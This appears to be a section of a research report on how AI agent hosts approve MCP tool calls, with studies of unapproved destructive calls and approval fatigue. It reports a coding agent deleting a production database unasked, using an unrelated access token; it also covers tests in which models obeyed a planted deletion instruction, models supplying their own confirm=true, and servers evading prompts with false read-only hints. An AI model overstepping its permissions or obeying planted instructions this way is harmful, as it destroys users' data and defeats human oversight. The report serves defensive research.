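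ChatGPT has a similar rule in developer mode, which lets users connect their own MCP servers and use both read and write tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT treats a tool as a write action unless `readOnlyHint` marks it read-only, and by default it asks for confirmation before write actions. OpenAI also warns on that page about malicious servers that try to steal information. Such a server could avoid the confirmation by marking its tools read-only.

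OpenAI's Codex CLI combines three of the hints. Yao and colleagues found that it asks unless a tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. An explicit warning takes priority. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that a tool with a destructive hint always requires approval, even if it also has a read-only hint. Together, the two descriptions give this test:

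```js
function codexAsks(a) {
  if (a.destructiveHint === true) return true;
  if (a.readOnlyHint === true) return false;
  return !(a.destructiveHint === false && a.openWorldHint === false);
}
```

Codex's test is close to the cautious one for missing hints, but a tool that may change something must also be closed-world to run without a prompt. Codex therefore runs `create_note` without asking but would ask before running a tool that sends email, even one accurately marked non-destructive. A tool that gives a stranger access to a shared folder could still run without a prompt if its author considered the company's storage a closed domain.

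Earlier versions of Codex did not apply the protocol's defaults when a tool omitted its hints. Before the code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, Codex asked for approval only if the server had sent `readOnlyHint: false` together with `destructiveHint: true` or `openWorldHint: true`. A tool that sent only `destructiveHint: true` did not trigger a prompt. The change made an explicit destructive hint sufficient by itself, but a tool with no hints still did not trigger a prompt. Codex now asks for approval unless it finds a reason to skip the prompt.

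Accounts of the current rule differ. A table in Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026) shows tools without hints running under Codex's `auto` setting, which matches the earlier code. Yao and colleagues traced a fixed later version and found that such tools trigger a prompt. Their account is the better guide because they read the whole path that a call takes.

Vaughan also describes a stricter setting called `writes`, which OpenAI added in July 2026. It lets tools marked read-only run without approval, unless they are also marked destructive, and requires approval for all other tools. A user who switched to it would start seeing prompts for `create_note`.

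### Letting a model decide

Some hosts have a second language model decide whether to approve each proposed call. Qwen Code, a terminal agent forked from Gemini CLI, uses such a model in its default mode instead of Gemini CLI's approval prompt.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In the optional auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call for dangers such as mass deletion or data theft. Claude Code immediately runs calls classified as safe and blocks those classified as risky, so the agent has to try another approach. The user sees a prompt only if the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks.

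Codex has a similar option called auto-review, but the hints help determine which calls the second model reviews. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reviews tool calls that need approval because of their hints or the user's settings, but not calls the policy already allows. A tool falsely marked `readOnlyHint: true` could therefore run without the user or the second model reviewing the call. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews the call whatever the tool's author claimed.

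### Three tools under five rules

The table applies each rule to the three tools under default settings, with a user present.

| Rule | Example hosts | `list_notes` (read-only) | `delete_note` (no hints) | `create_note` (non-destructive, closed-world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every call | Gemini CLI | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Ask unless read-only | VS Code | Run | Ask | Ask |
| Combine several hints | Codex CLI | Run | Ask | Run |
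| Ask for nothing | Cline, Goose | Run | Run | Run |
| Let a model judge | Qwen Code | Model decides | Model decides | Model decides |

If the developer of `delete_note` adds `destructiveHint: true`, none of the first four rows changes, because some hosts ignore the hint and the others already ask for approval. Removing the hints from `create_note` does change a result, because Codex would start asking for approval. Under these rules, a hint changes the outcome almost only when it indicates lower risk. The exception is a destructive hint in Codex on a tool that is also marked read-only.

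An author who wants fewer prompts also gets different results in different hosts. Marking `list_notes` read-only removes its prompt in VS Code and Codex CLI, but the two hints on `create_note` remove its prompt only in Codex CLI. No hint removes a prompt in Gemini CLI.

### Claude, Cursor and OpenAI's programming interface

In Claude's chat applications, a read-only hint can remove the approval prompt, and a destructive hint always triggers one. These rules determine whether `list_notes` triggers a prompt, but not whether the other two tools do.

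Yao and colleagues found that 60.7% of pairings between an application and a destructive tool had no enforced approval across 25 open-source applications. The share fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from documentation. It would have fallen to 47.4% if the seven had enforced approval for every pairing. Because most destructive tools have no hints, these seven applications must by default require approval for nearly all unmarked destructive tools.

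This suggests Claude Desktop and Cursor would both ask before running `delete_note`. It doesn't show whether Cursor reads hints or asks about every tool, because the difference for one application would barely change the total.

OpenAI's Responses API can connect a model directly to a remote MCP server. By default, it requests approval for every call, according to documentation from Apache ShardingSphere, an open-source database project. Probo's *OpenAI API*, a guide from another server's developer, also describes omitting the `require_approval` setting as equivalent to setting it to `"always"`. The API returns an approval request, which the developer's application must show to a user, and the application sends the answer in a second request. OpenAI can't check that a person answered, so a developer could write code that approves every call.

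Developers can set `require_approval` to `"never"` for the whole server or only for named tools. They can also exempt every tool that the server marks read-only, so the server's hints affect which calls need approval. An OpenAI example uses `"never"` for the company's public documentation server, which has only read-only tools, and recommends approvals when sharing sensitive data. If the login that developers supply can change data, Probo advises against using `"never"` without also restricting the available tools.

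OpenAI's Agents SDK, one of the 16 toolkits, has the opposite default for local servers and runs their tools without approval. A developer who moves an agent from the Responses API to a local server could lose the prompts without changing any approval setting.

### Approvals that a host remembers

Most users don't want to answer the same question every time, so many hosts let an answer apply to later calls. An agent from Snowflake, a data storage company, offers to allow a single call, and Snowflake's *Permission modes* explains that an approval typically lasts for the rest of the chat. The user can also make the approval permanent. ChatGPT can remember a yes or a no for one tool until the end of the conversation, but asks again if the user refreshes the page.

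The remembered answer usually covers more than the user saw. Vaughan, in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how Codex stores an "Allow and remember" choice under the server, the connector and the tool's name, but not the arguments. If `delete_note` works this way, a user who approves the deletion of "old draft" and remembers the answer also approves the deletion of "tax records 2025". A planted instruction could later make the agent delete that second note without a prompt, even though the user has never seen its title.

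A remembered approval makes more sense for `list_notes`, where the arguments matter less, or for a tool such as `create_note` whose mistakes are easy to clean up. It is a poor fit for tools that delete, send or pay. The `writes` setting in Codex removes the option to remember an approval, so each call to a tool that may change something needs a new one. It doesn't distinguish creating from deleting, so someone creating 20 notes would have to approve each one.

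A host could instead save the approval for a tool together with some of its arguments, such as one folder or one recipient. The host would then need to identify which arguments determine the harm, and the existing hints don't specify them.

An approval setting can also apply more widely than users expect. Snowflake's agent has a mode that approves every call, and it applies to the whole machine. Someone who turns it on for a harmless experiment in one chat also turns off the prompts in every other project on that computer.

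### Permission lists and company policy

Users can also decide in advance which tools an agent may call. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, the Codex guide to MCP servers, describes an enabled list and a disabled list of tools for each server. Codex applies the disabled list second, so a tool on both lists is unavailable. An enabled list is safer if the server's author later adds a tool, because the new tool stays unavailable until the user lists it, whereas with only a disabled list it becomes available at once.

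The remaining tools can have different approval settings. In this example, the user is asked about every tool on the notes server except `list_notes`:

```toml
[mcp_servers.notes]
enabled_tools = ["list_notes", "create_note", "delete_note"]
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"

[mcp_servers.notes.tools.list_notes]
approval_mode = "approve"
```

These settings replace the author's judgement with the user's. They would work just as well if `list_notes` had no hints, but the user has to know what each tool does and repeat the work for each server.

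Codex can also block tools based on their hints. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a setting, `destructive_enabled`, that blocks any tool in a connected app that "advertises" a destructive hint, and a similar setting for open-world tools. The model can't use a blocked tool even if the user would have approved the call. If the code follows the reference's wording, the filter would block a deletion tool honestly marked as destructive but not an unmarked `delete_note`, which advertises no hint. Codex would still ask before running the unmarked tool.

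When several settings apply, their order determines the result. In Claude Code, rules that deny a tool or require asking the user take effect before auto mode's classifier evaluates the call, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. A user who has denied `delete_note` can therefore turn on auto mode without the classifier reversing that decision.

A company can also limit its employees' choices. OpenAI's *Config basics* gives the example of an organisation that forbids users to turn off approval prompts or remove the sandbox on the machines it manages. Anthropic lets administrators disable auto mode. These limits are useful because the employee who finds the prompts annoying is not always the person who would be harmed if a database were lost.

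Settings stored with a project need a different protection. Someone could publish a repository whose configuration file approves a dangerous tool in advance, and a developer might download the repository without ever looking at that file. Codex loads a project's configuration only after the user chooses to trust the project.

### Runs with no user present

When no user is present, a host that would normally ask for approval must either refuse the tool call, as Codex CLI does, or run it, as Crush does.

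The name of a setting doesn't always make its effect clear. In OpenAI's programming interface, setting `require_approval` to `"never"` runs tool calls without asking for approval. In Codex, `--ask-for-approval never` also removes the prompts, but the sandbox still applies, and it can be read-only, so that Codex can read files but not change them. A more selective policy automatically rejects chosen kinds of request, including questions that MCP servers send through elicitation, and leaves the others for the user.

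Vaughan recommends against `writes` for automated runs because it would wait for approval from someone who isn't there, and suggests `auto` with suitable sandbox limits. Under the rule that Yao and colleagues found, `auto` would still require approval for `delete_note`. A job that worked during testing could then fail on its first unattended run. If the developer responded by approving everything, the job would finish, but it would also carry out any deletion that a planted instruction triggered.

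It is better to approve by name the few tools the job needs and refuse the rest. A nightly summary of new notes needs `list_notes` and perhaps `create_note`, but it doesn't need `delete_note`, so the job still works if that tool is refused. The developer can choose the tools in advance for a narrow task, but not for an open-ended one such as "keep my notes tidy".

A reviewing model can also stand in for an absent user. OpenAI says Codex's auto-review refuses an action if the review fails or takes too long, so a broken reviewer stops the job rather than letting every call through. But auto-review works only under approval policies that allow prompts, so setting the policy to `never` also turns off the reviewer.

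### Why hosts differ

According to Model Context Protocol, hosts serve both developers of autonomous agents, who prefer sandboxes to prompts, and companies, which want more detailed hints.

For the first group, approval prompts defeat the purpose of an agent that can work alone for an hour. A sandbox lets the agent act freely within limits that apply regardless of its instructions. Codex, for example, normally lets commands change files only in the current workspace and gives them no network access. It keeps the project's version history and its own configuration folder read-only, so a mistaken command can't erase the history or loosen the settings.

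Codex also recommends giving the agent more freedom when mistakes are easier to undo. In a folder under version control, it suggests letting the agent edit files without asking, and in other folders it suggests read-only access. The MCP hints can't express how easily a mistake can be undone.

This approach has a weakness: a sandbox around the agent doesn't contain a remote tool. If an online service stores the notes, `delete_note` runs on that service's computers, and the agent's machine only sends the request. Codex's network rules cover programs that its commands start, but not calls to an MCP server. VS Code's exemption fits the risk better because it applies when the server itself is in a sandbox, though a sandboxed server with access to an online account could still delete data there.

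In a company, one administrator may be responsible for thousands of employees and hundreds of tools. Model Context Protocol suggests feeding hints into a policy engine, a program that checks each call against company rules. The engine could combine the hints with other evidence, so it wouldn't depend on every hint being true.

Some products try to serve both groups. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and a full-access mode that "removes friction at the expense of oversight". OpenAI added auto-review as a third choice. According to OpenAI, its desktop application always offers the option to ask for approval, but users must enable auto-review or full access in the settings before selecting either. A user who never opens the settings therefore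 keeps the prompts.

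## Confirming too little: destructive calls that run without approval

Either the host, through its approval rule, or the server can prompt a person for approval. A destructive call runs without approval when neither does. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database this way, and both the company and its cloud provider published accounts of the incident.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

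PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which those businesses relied on. The agent was running in Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into mismatched login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The deletion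 took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main point. Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, carried out the request at once because the token was valid, just as it would have for a deployment script. The API had no way to undo a deletion, whereas people who deleted the same kind of volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

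The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data.

Railway's lack of an approval step is well established, but Cursor's is less so. Crane quotes Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands but doesn't say which approval setting was in use. Cursor may have failed to show a prompt, or someone may have turned its prompts off. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, but the episode shows that a written rule can't replace an approval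 step.

The agent sent its request with a general command-line program, so a hint on an MCP deletion tool couldn't have helped. Cursor could have stopped the request only by asking about the command itself. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email. Railway instead made deletions reversible by delaying API deletions for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). A delay helps even when nobody is watching, though it wouldn't suit a tool that sends messages or makes payments.

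### Five ways a server can handle a destructive call

Yao and colleagues estimated how often MCP servers leave out a confirmation by reading the servers' code without running it. They began with the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry and kept the 17,554 that were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They then selected the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random.

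The researchers' search program found 16,711 tools in the 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. They set aside 100 they had used to develop the program and sampled 366 of the rest. Two language models from different companies classified each sampled tool separately, and a third settled the cases where they differed. The models classified 269 of the 366 as destructive.

The researchers then sorted the destructive tools into five tiers, according to the strongest confirmation the server applies by default.

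| Tier | What the server does | Example | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, no check | Acts at once, with no destructive hint | A `delete_file` tool that removes the file | 70% |
| T1, hint only | Acts at once, but its author has set `destructiveHint: true` | A `delete_contact` tool marked destructive | 20% |
| T2, model can confirm | Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | A tool that replies "Set confirm=true to delete" | 8.9% |
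| T3, asks if possible | Asks the user through elicitation, but acts anyway if the host can't relay the question | The registry's tool for deleting an entire database | 0.2% |
| T4, requires an answer | Refuses unless a person has answered | A tool that returns an error if the host doesn't support elicitation | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%) have no confirmation on the server. This figure combines tools with no check and tools with only a hint. The split between these two groups is much less certain, since the interval for hint-only tools runs from 6% to 44%. The split currently makes little practical difference, because a destructive hint did not affect whether the user saw a prompt on 39 of the 41 hosts in the study.

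The researchers extrapolated from 269 tools to the whole registry by weighting each tool by the number of tools it represented. In the 800 random repositories, for example, the program had provisionally put 404 flagged tools in the lowest tier, and the models examined 71 of them, so each represented 5.7 flagged tools. Each repository represented about 22 in the registry, which gave each examined tool a weight of roughly 123. A tool from the same group in the 200 most popular repositories had a weight of 7.

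These weights couldn't correct for the destructive tools that the program failed to flag. In the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, the program missed 83% of the destructive tools. None of the missed tools belonged to the top two tiers. The program flagged tools partly by looking for confirmation code, so the flagged tools were more likely than average to contain it. Tools that accept a confirmation from the model made up 28% of the flagged destructive tools, but 8.9% after the researchers added the missed ones.

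The 90% estimate includes this correction, which depends heavily on the 17 repositories that contained all the missed tools. But the estimate stays between 87% and 91% if any one repository is left out.

The models may also have mislabelled some tools. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and they agreed with the models on the tier of 58. They disagreed more often about which tools were destructive. In 5 of the 56 cases where the people were sure, the models had labelled something reversible or harmless as destructive, such as renaming a project. At that rate, about 12% of the flagged tools that the models called destructive don't deserve the label. The models did better on code whose tier the researchers knew in advance, and correctly placed all 20 of the tools in that set with deliberately altered confirmation code.

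### When the host can't relay the question

Elicitation is the only way within MCP for a server to put a question to a person, and few authors use it to guard destructive tools. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it. In 19 of them, a total of 168 tools ask the user by default before a destructive action. Yao and colleagues read the code of these tools to find out what happens when the host can't relay the question:

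- 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead.
- 30 go ahead without any confirmation.
- 38 refuse.

So 77% of the tools whose authors had written a question for the user can still run if the user never sees it.

Accepting confirmation from the model is barely stricter than running the call without confirmation. In the notes test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` on the first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it. The user had requested the deletion, so no harm followed, but the `confirm` argument didn't create the pause that whoever added it would have wanted.

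Some server authors whose tools run without asking for approval, including the QGIS server's author, say they expect the host to ask. A Kubernetes server's confirmation rules also let calls proceed by default when elicitation is unavailable. This choice is practical because a tool that refused would stop working in every host without elicitation.

But only six of the 32 hosts without a default approval step show a server's questions to the user without extra setup. On the other 26, a tool that proceeds when it can't prompt the user will run without approval.

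### Approval steps in 1,714 applications

The 16 toolkits among those 32 hosts mostly leave approval to the developers who build applications with them. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined whether application developers implement it. They collected 1,723 open-source applications with at least ten stars from GitHub. They used a language model to read up to 20 relevant files from each and judge whether the code made a tool call wait for the user's permission.

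It found such a step in 638 (37.2%) of the 1,714 applications that it or the researchers could classify. ChatMCP, one of the 638, opens a dialog that the user must answer before the tool runs. NextChat, by contrast, passes the model's request straight to the tool and writes a line in a log.

More of the applications, 77.2%, let the user turn servers or tools on and off in advance. This keeps an agent away from tools the user never needs. But someone who turns on `delete_note` to remove one old note has also allowed every later deletion until they turn it off again. A fifth of the applications had neither this control nor an approval step. Most of these kept logs, which can help someone work out what happened after a deletion but can't prevent it.

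On 50 applications the researchers labelled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 98.3% of the time across all the study's categories, excluding cases where the model answered that it was unsure.

The 37.2% is close to the 32% reported by Yao and colleagues, who found an approval step based on fixed rules in 8 of 25 popular applications, but the two studies measured different things. Majeed and colleagues recorded whether an approval step existed anywhere in the relevant code, while Yao's team recorded whether a new user would meet one without changing any settings. Their descriptions of the desktop application 5ire differ. Majeed's team describes it as asking before each tool call, with options to allow the tool always, once or never, while Yao's team lists it as having no approval step by default. The feature may be off in a new installation, or the developers may have changed it between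 the versions the two teams examined.

An application can contain an approval step that is switched off, so the share of applications in Majeed's sample that require approval by default is probably below 37.2%. The sample is also broader than Yao's. About a fifth of it is tools for building and testing AI systems, whose users are developers and may need approval prompts less.

### Pairing each tool with each host

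Either the host or the server can prevent a destructive call from running without approval, the host by always asking the user and the server by requiring confirmation. To estimate how often both safeguards are missing, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 host applications and weighted the resulting 6,725 pairs so that the tools represented the registry.

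They first checked whether the host would prompt for that tool under its default settings. If it wouldn't, they checked whether the server would ask for approval itself. A tool can get approval through a separate web page on any host, but elicitation works only if the host shows the question to the user. If the host doesn't show it, a tool that uses elicitation refuses to run if it is in the strictest tier and runs without approval if it isn't.

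| Outcome by default | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host prompts the user | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks outside the protocol | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A second model decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The call runs without enforced approval | 60.7% | 74.9% |

The 60.7% follows almost directly from the hosts' defaults. Sixteen of the 25 applications have no approval step, and these account for 64% of the pairs. The servers' prompts and refusals reduce that share by only about three percentage points. The share is higher across all 41 hosts because the 16 toolkits add many more pairs in which the host doesn't request approval.

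The result therefore depends heavily on which hosts are on the list, and it falls to 47.5% when the seven closed-source applications are included. The choice of tools matters less. Adding the destructive tools that the search program missed raises the share for all 41 hosts from 74.9% to 77.3%.

The 60.7% figure counts every host equally, however many people use it, and every tool equally, however often agents call it, so it doesn't measure the share of destructive calls that run without approval. That share could be much lower if most people use hosts that prompt. It could also be higher, because many users choose "always allow" or turn prompts off. Measuring it would require records of real calls and approvals, which neither study had.

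When the researchers ran seven of the hosts with the notes server, the hosts behaved as the AI agents had expected from reading their code. The exception was opencode, because the version the researchers ran did not yet support elicitation.

### How often models carried out a planted deletion

Missing approval does no harm as long as the model calls only the tools the user wants. The notes test gives some idea of how often models under attack call other tools. In the version with a planted instruction to delete the tax records, Yao and colleagues ran each of five low-cost models 240 times, split evenly across four toolkits with no default approval step.

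| Model | Runs in which the tax records were deleted | Share of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 | 64% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0% |

The four models that ever deleted the records did so in 479 of their 960 runs. The choice of toolkit made little difference, as each toolkit had between 105 and 126 deletions in 240 runs.

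In one version of the server, which had only a destructive hint, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded because nothing checked the model's request before the deletion ran. Where the server required `confirm=true`, the model supplied the confirmation itself in each of the 299 attempts that succeeded, out of 344, so the requirement stopped about one attempt in eight.

These rates describe five inexpensive models and one small task, so they can't be generalized to other agents. DeepSeek had no failures, which shows that a cheap model can resist this attack but not that it would resist a different one. A model that ignores planted instructions can also still misjudge its task. The PocketOS agent ran on a flagship model, and neither Crane nor Railway mentions an attacker.

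### Three changes that would reduce unapproved calls

Yao and colleagues recalculated the pairs under three possible changes. The table gives the results for the 25 applications. Its last column covers tools that the search program had flagged but the models judged harmless. The refusals include cases where the host had already asked the user, so the current figure is slightly higher than in the previous table.

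| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses a destructive call | User must answer for a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |

Universal host support for elicitation, which lets servers send users questions through the host, would change little because most destructive tools don't use it. Host support would become more valuable if server authors used elicitation more. For now, a host developer who adds only elicitation support leaves most users as exposed to unapproved destructive calls as before.

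The second change would make servers responsible for approval. Every destructive tool would have to get a person's approval through elicitation or refuse to run, except for the few that already get it outside the protocol. No destructive call could then run without approval, but most couldn't run at all, because only 7 of the 25 applications show elicitation questions by default. The other 18 make up 72% of the pairs, and nearly all of those would end in a refusal.

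Some of these refusals would come after the user had already agreed in the host's own prompt, which the server can't see. This happens in 14.4% of the pairs across all 41 hosts. The researchers' proposed declaration of human approval could prevent these refusals, but it wouldn't help with hosts that don't ask the user for approval.

An author can still reasonably choose refusal for a particular tool. For one that deletes whole databases, failing to run in most hosts may be acceptable. Such a tool could instead return a preview of what it would delete and leave the data alone, which would be less disruptive. But requiring refusal for every destructive tool would push users towards servers that don't ask for confirmation, at least until more hosts support elicitation.

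Asking for approval unless a tool is marked safe, meaning read-only or non-destructive, works far better. The unapproved share would fall to 5.4% for both the 25 applications and all 41 hosts, since every host would follow the same rule. The remainder would be destructive tools that their authors have wrongly marked safe and whose servers don't ask for confirmation.

The 5.4% is probably too low for the registry as a whole because it covers only flagged tools, and the program is less likely to flag a destructive tool that has a reassuring hint. With the missed tools included, the share for all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%. The true figure could be higher because the calculation assumes that tools the program never found have no hints and would therefore trigger a prompt.

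A stricter version of the rule would skip the prompt only for read-only tools, as VS Code does. It would also catch tools wrongly marked `destructiveHint: false`, but users would have to approve every tool correctly marked as only adding something. The researchers don't estimate how many prompts this would add.

Both versions assume that tool authors wouldn't change their labels in response. If some began marking dangerous tools as safe to avoid the prompts, the share of destructive calls that run without approval would rise again.

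The main drawback is that users would have to answer more questions about harmless tools. In the 25 applications, the share of pairs in which the user must answer such a question would be about two and a half times as high as it is now. Across all 41 hosts, it would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%, a larger jump because the toolkits currently never ask for approval. The calculation counts every approval as protection, whether or not the user reads the prompt.

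The 82.6% also covers only harmless tools that the program flagged because they looked dangerous. It excludes most ordinary reading tools, but an unmarked `list_notes` would trigger a prompt under the same rule, and an agent may call such a tool many times in one task.

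## Confirming too much: approval fatigue and the turn to automated review

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it and refuse calls they don't want. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless calls may approve the next one without reading it, a loss of attention that security researchers call approval fatigue. The estimated benefit of asking about every tool not marked safe does not account for this, because it includes every approval as protection.

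### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse a dangerous call. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

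The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table shows how often the testers and the classifier agreed, calculated from the published totals and disagreements.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
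| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, so they would have made a poor second check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been in more of a hurry from the start.

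Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts might keep the rejection rate near 17%, but raising it well above that would take something else, such as a clearer prompt or a reviewer with more at stake.

The 13.6% may not hold for all approval prompts. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, and the study tested only one style of prompt in one coding agent. The testers were not risking their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. On their own code, they might have been more careful or more hurried. The 89% is impressive only if the classifier also lets ordinary work through, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured how it handles ordinary work separately,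 in March.

### What users do with prompts in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most of the calls are probably harmless. If one call in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Trębacz and colleagues report that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, also approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

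Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people read the plans. But users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the gap overstates the difference in attention.

The settings that users choose are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns off all prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, though that figure includes people who exempted only one harmless command.

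So for many users, the realistic alternative to automated review was a mixture of quick approvals, broad exemptions and no prompts at all, rather than careful reading of every prompt. Too many prompts can lead users to turn them off entirely.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) independently supports this. It analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval, which users often turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action, and a few reports had both problems. Incident reports can't show how often approvals fail, because they leave out the cases where a prompt worked.

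*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A host that learns from past answers and stops asking about a tool after ten quick approvals might therefore be treating the user's tiredness as consent.

However, approving fewer steps doesn't always mean paying less attention. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users let Claude Code run on its own more often but also interrupted it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Those users seem to have moved from checking each call to watching the work as a whole. This can catch an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but not in time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

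### An independent test with fewer prompts

If too many prompts make people careless, showing fewer should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested several ways of reducing the number of prompts. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and the evening after it. The assigned tasks needed 11 of the actions. The other seven went further than the user had asked, for example by reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

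One group approved or denied every action. A second group used a model that let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the group for approval, including all seven that nobody had requested. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
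|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not raise the share of unrequested actions that people blocked. For the timesheet, 35% of those asked to approve every action allowed the deletion, against 36% of those who saw only the screened prompts. This suggests that removing a few prompts from a short session gains little. It doesn't refute approval fatigue, since even 18 prompts take less than three minutes.

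The rules, by contrast, failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to a prompt, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. A rule of "never" would have blocked the timesheet deletion, but few people wanted to give up the chance to decide case by case. Setting up the rules also took time, so the total time was not reliably lower than for approving everything.

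The comparison has weaknesses. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. That group's difference from the screened group was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The actions were simulated, so no participant could lose anything.

Participants asked to approve every action still blocked unrequested ones more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Several differences could explain this. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long session, so participants had a reason to stay alert. They could also see the day's tasks, so they could refuse a purchase because nobody had asked for it.

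### Browser warnings and Android permissions

Research on older kinds of prompt suggests that both design and frequency matter. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. They clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. Certificate warnings are more often false alarms.

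The two browsers differed in how the warning looked, how many clicks it took to continue, and whether the browser remembered an exception, so the gap can't be attributed to one feature. But it shows that people ignore some warnings more often than others. Frequency also seemed to matter, because Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often and more quickly than rarer ones.

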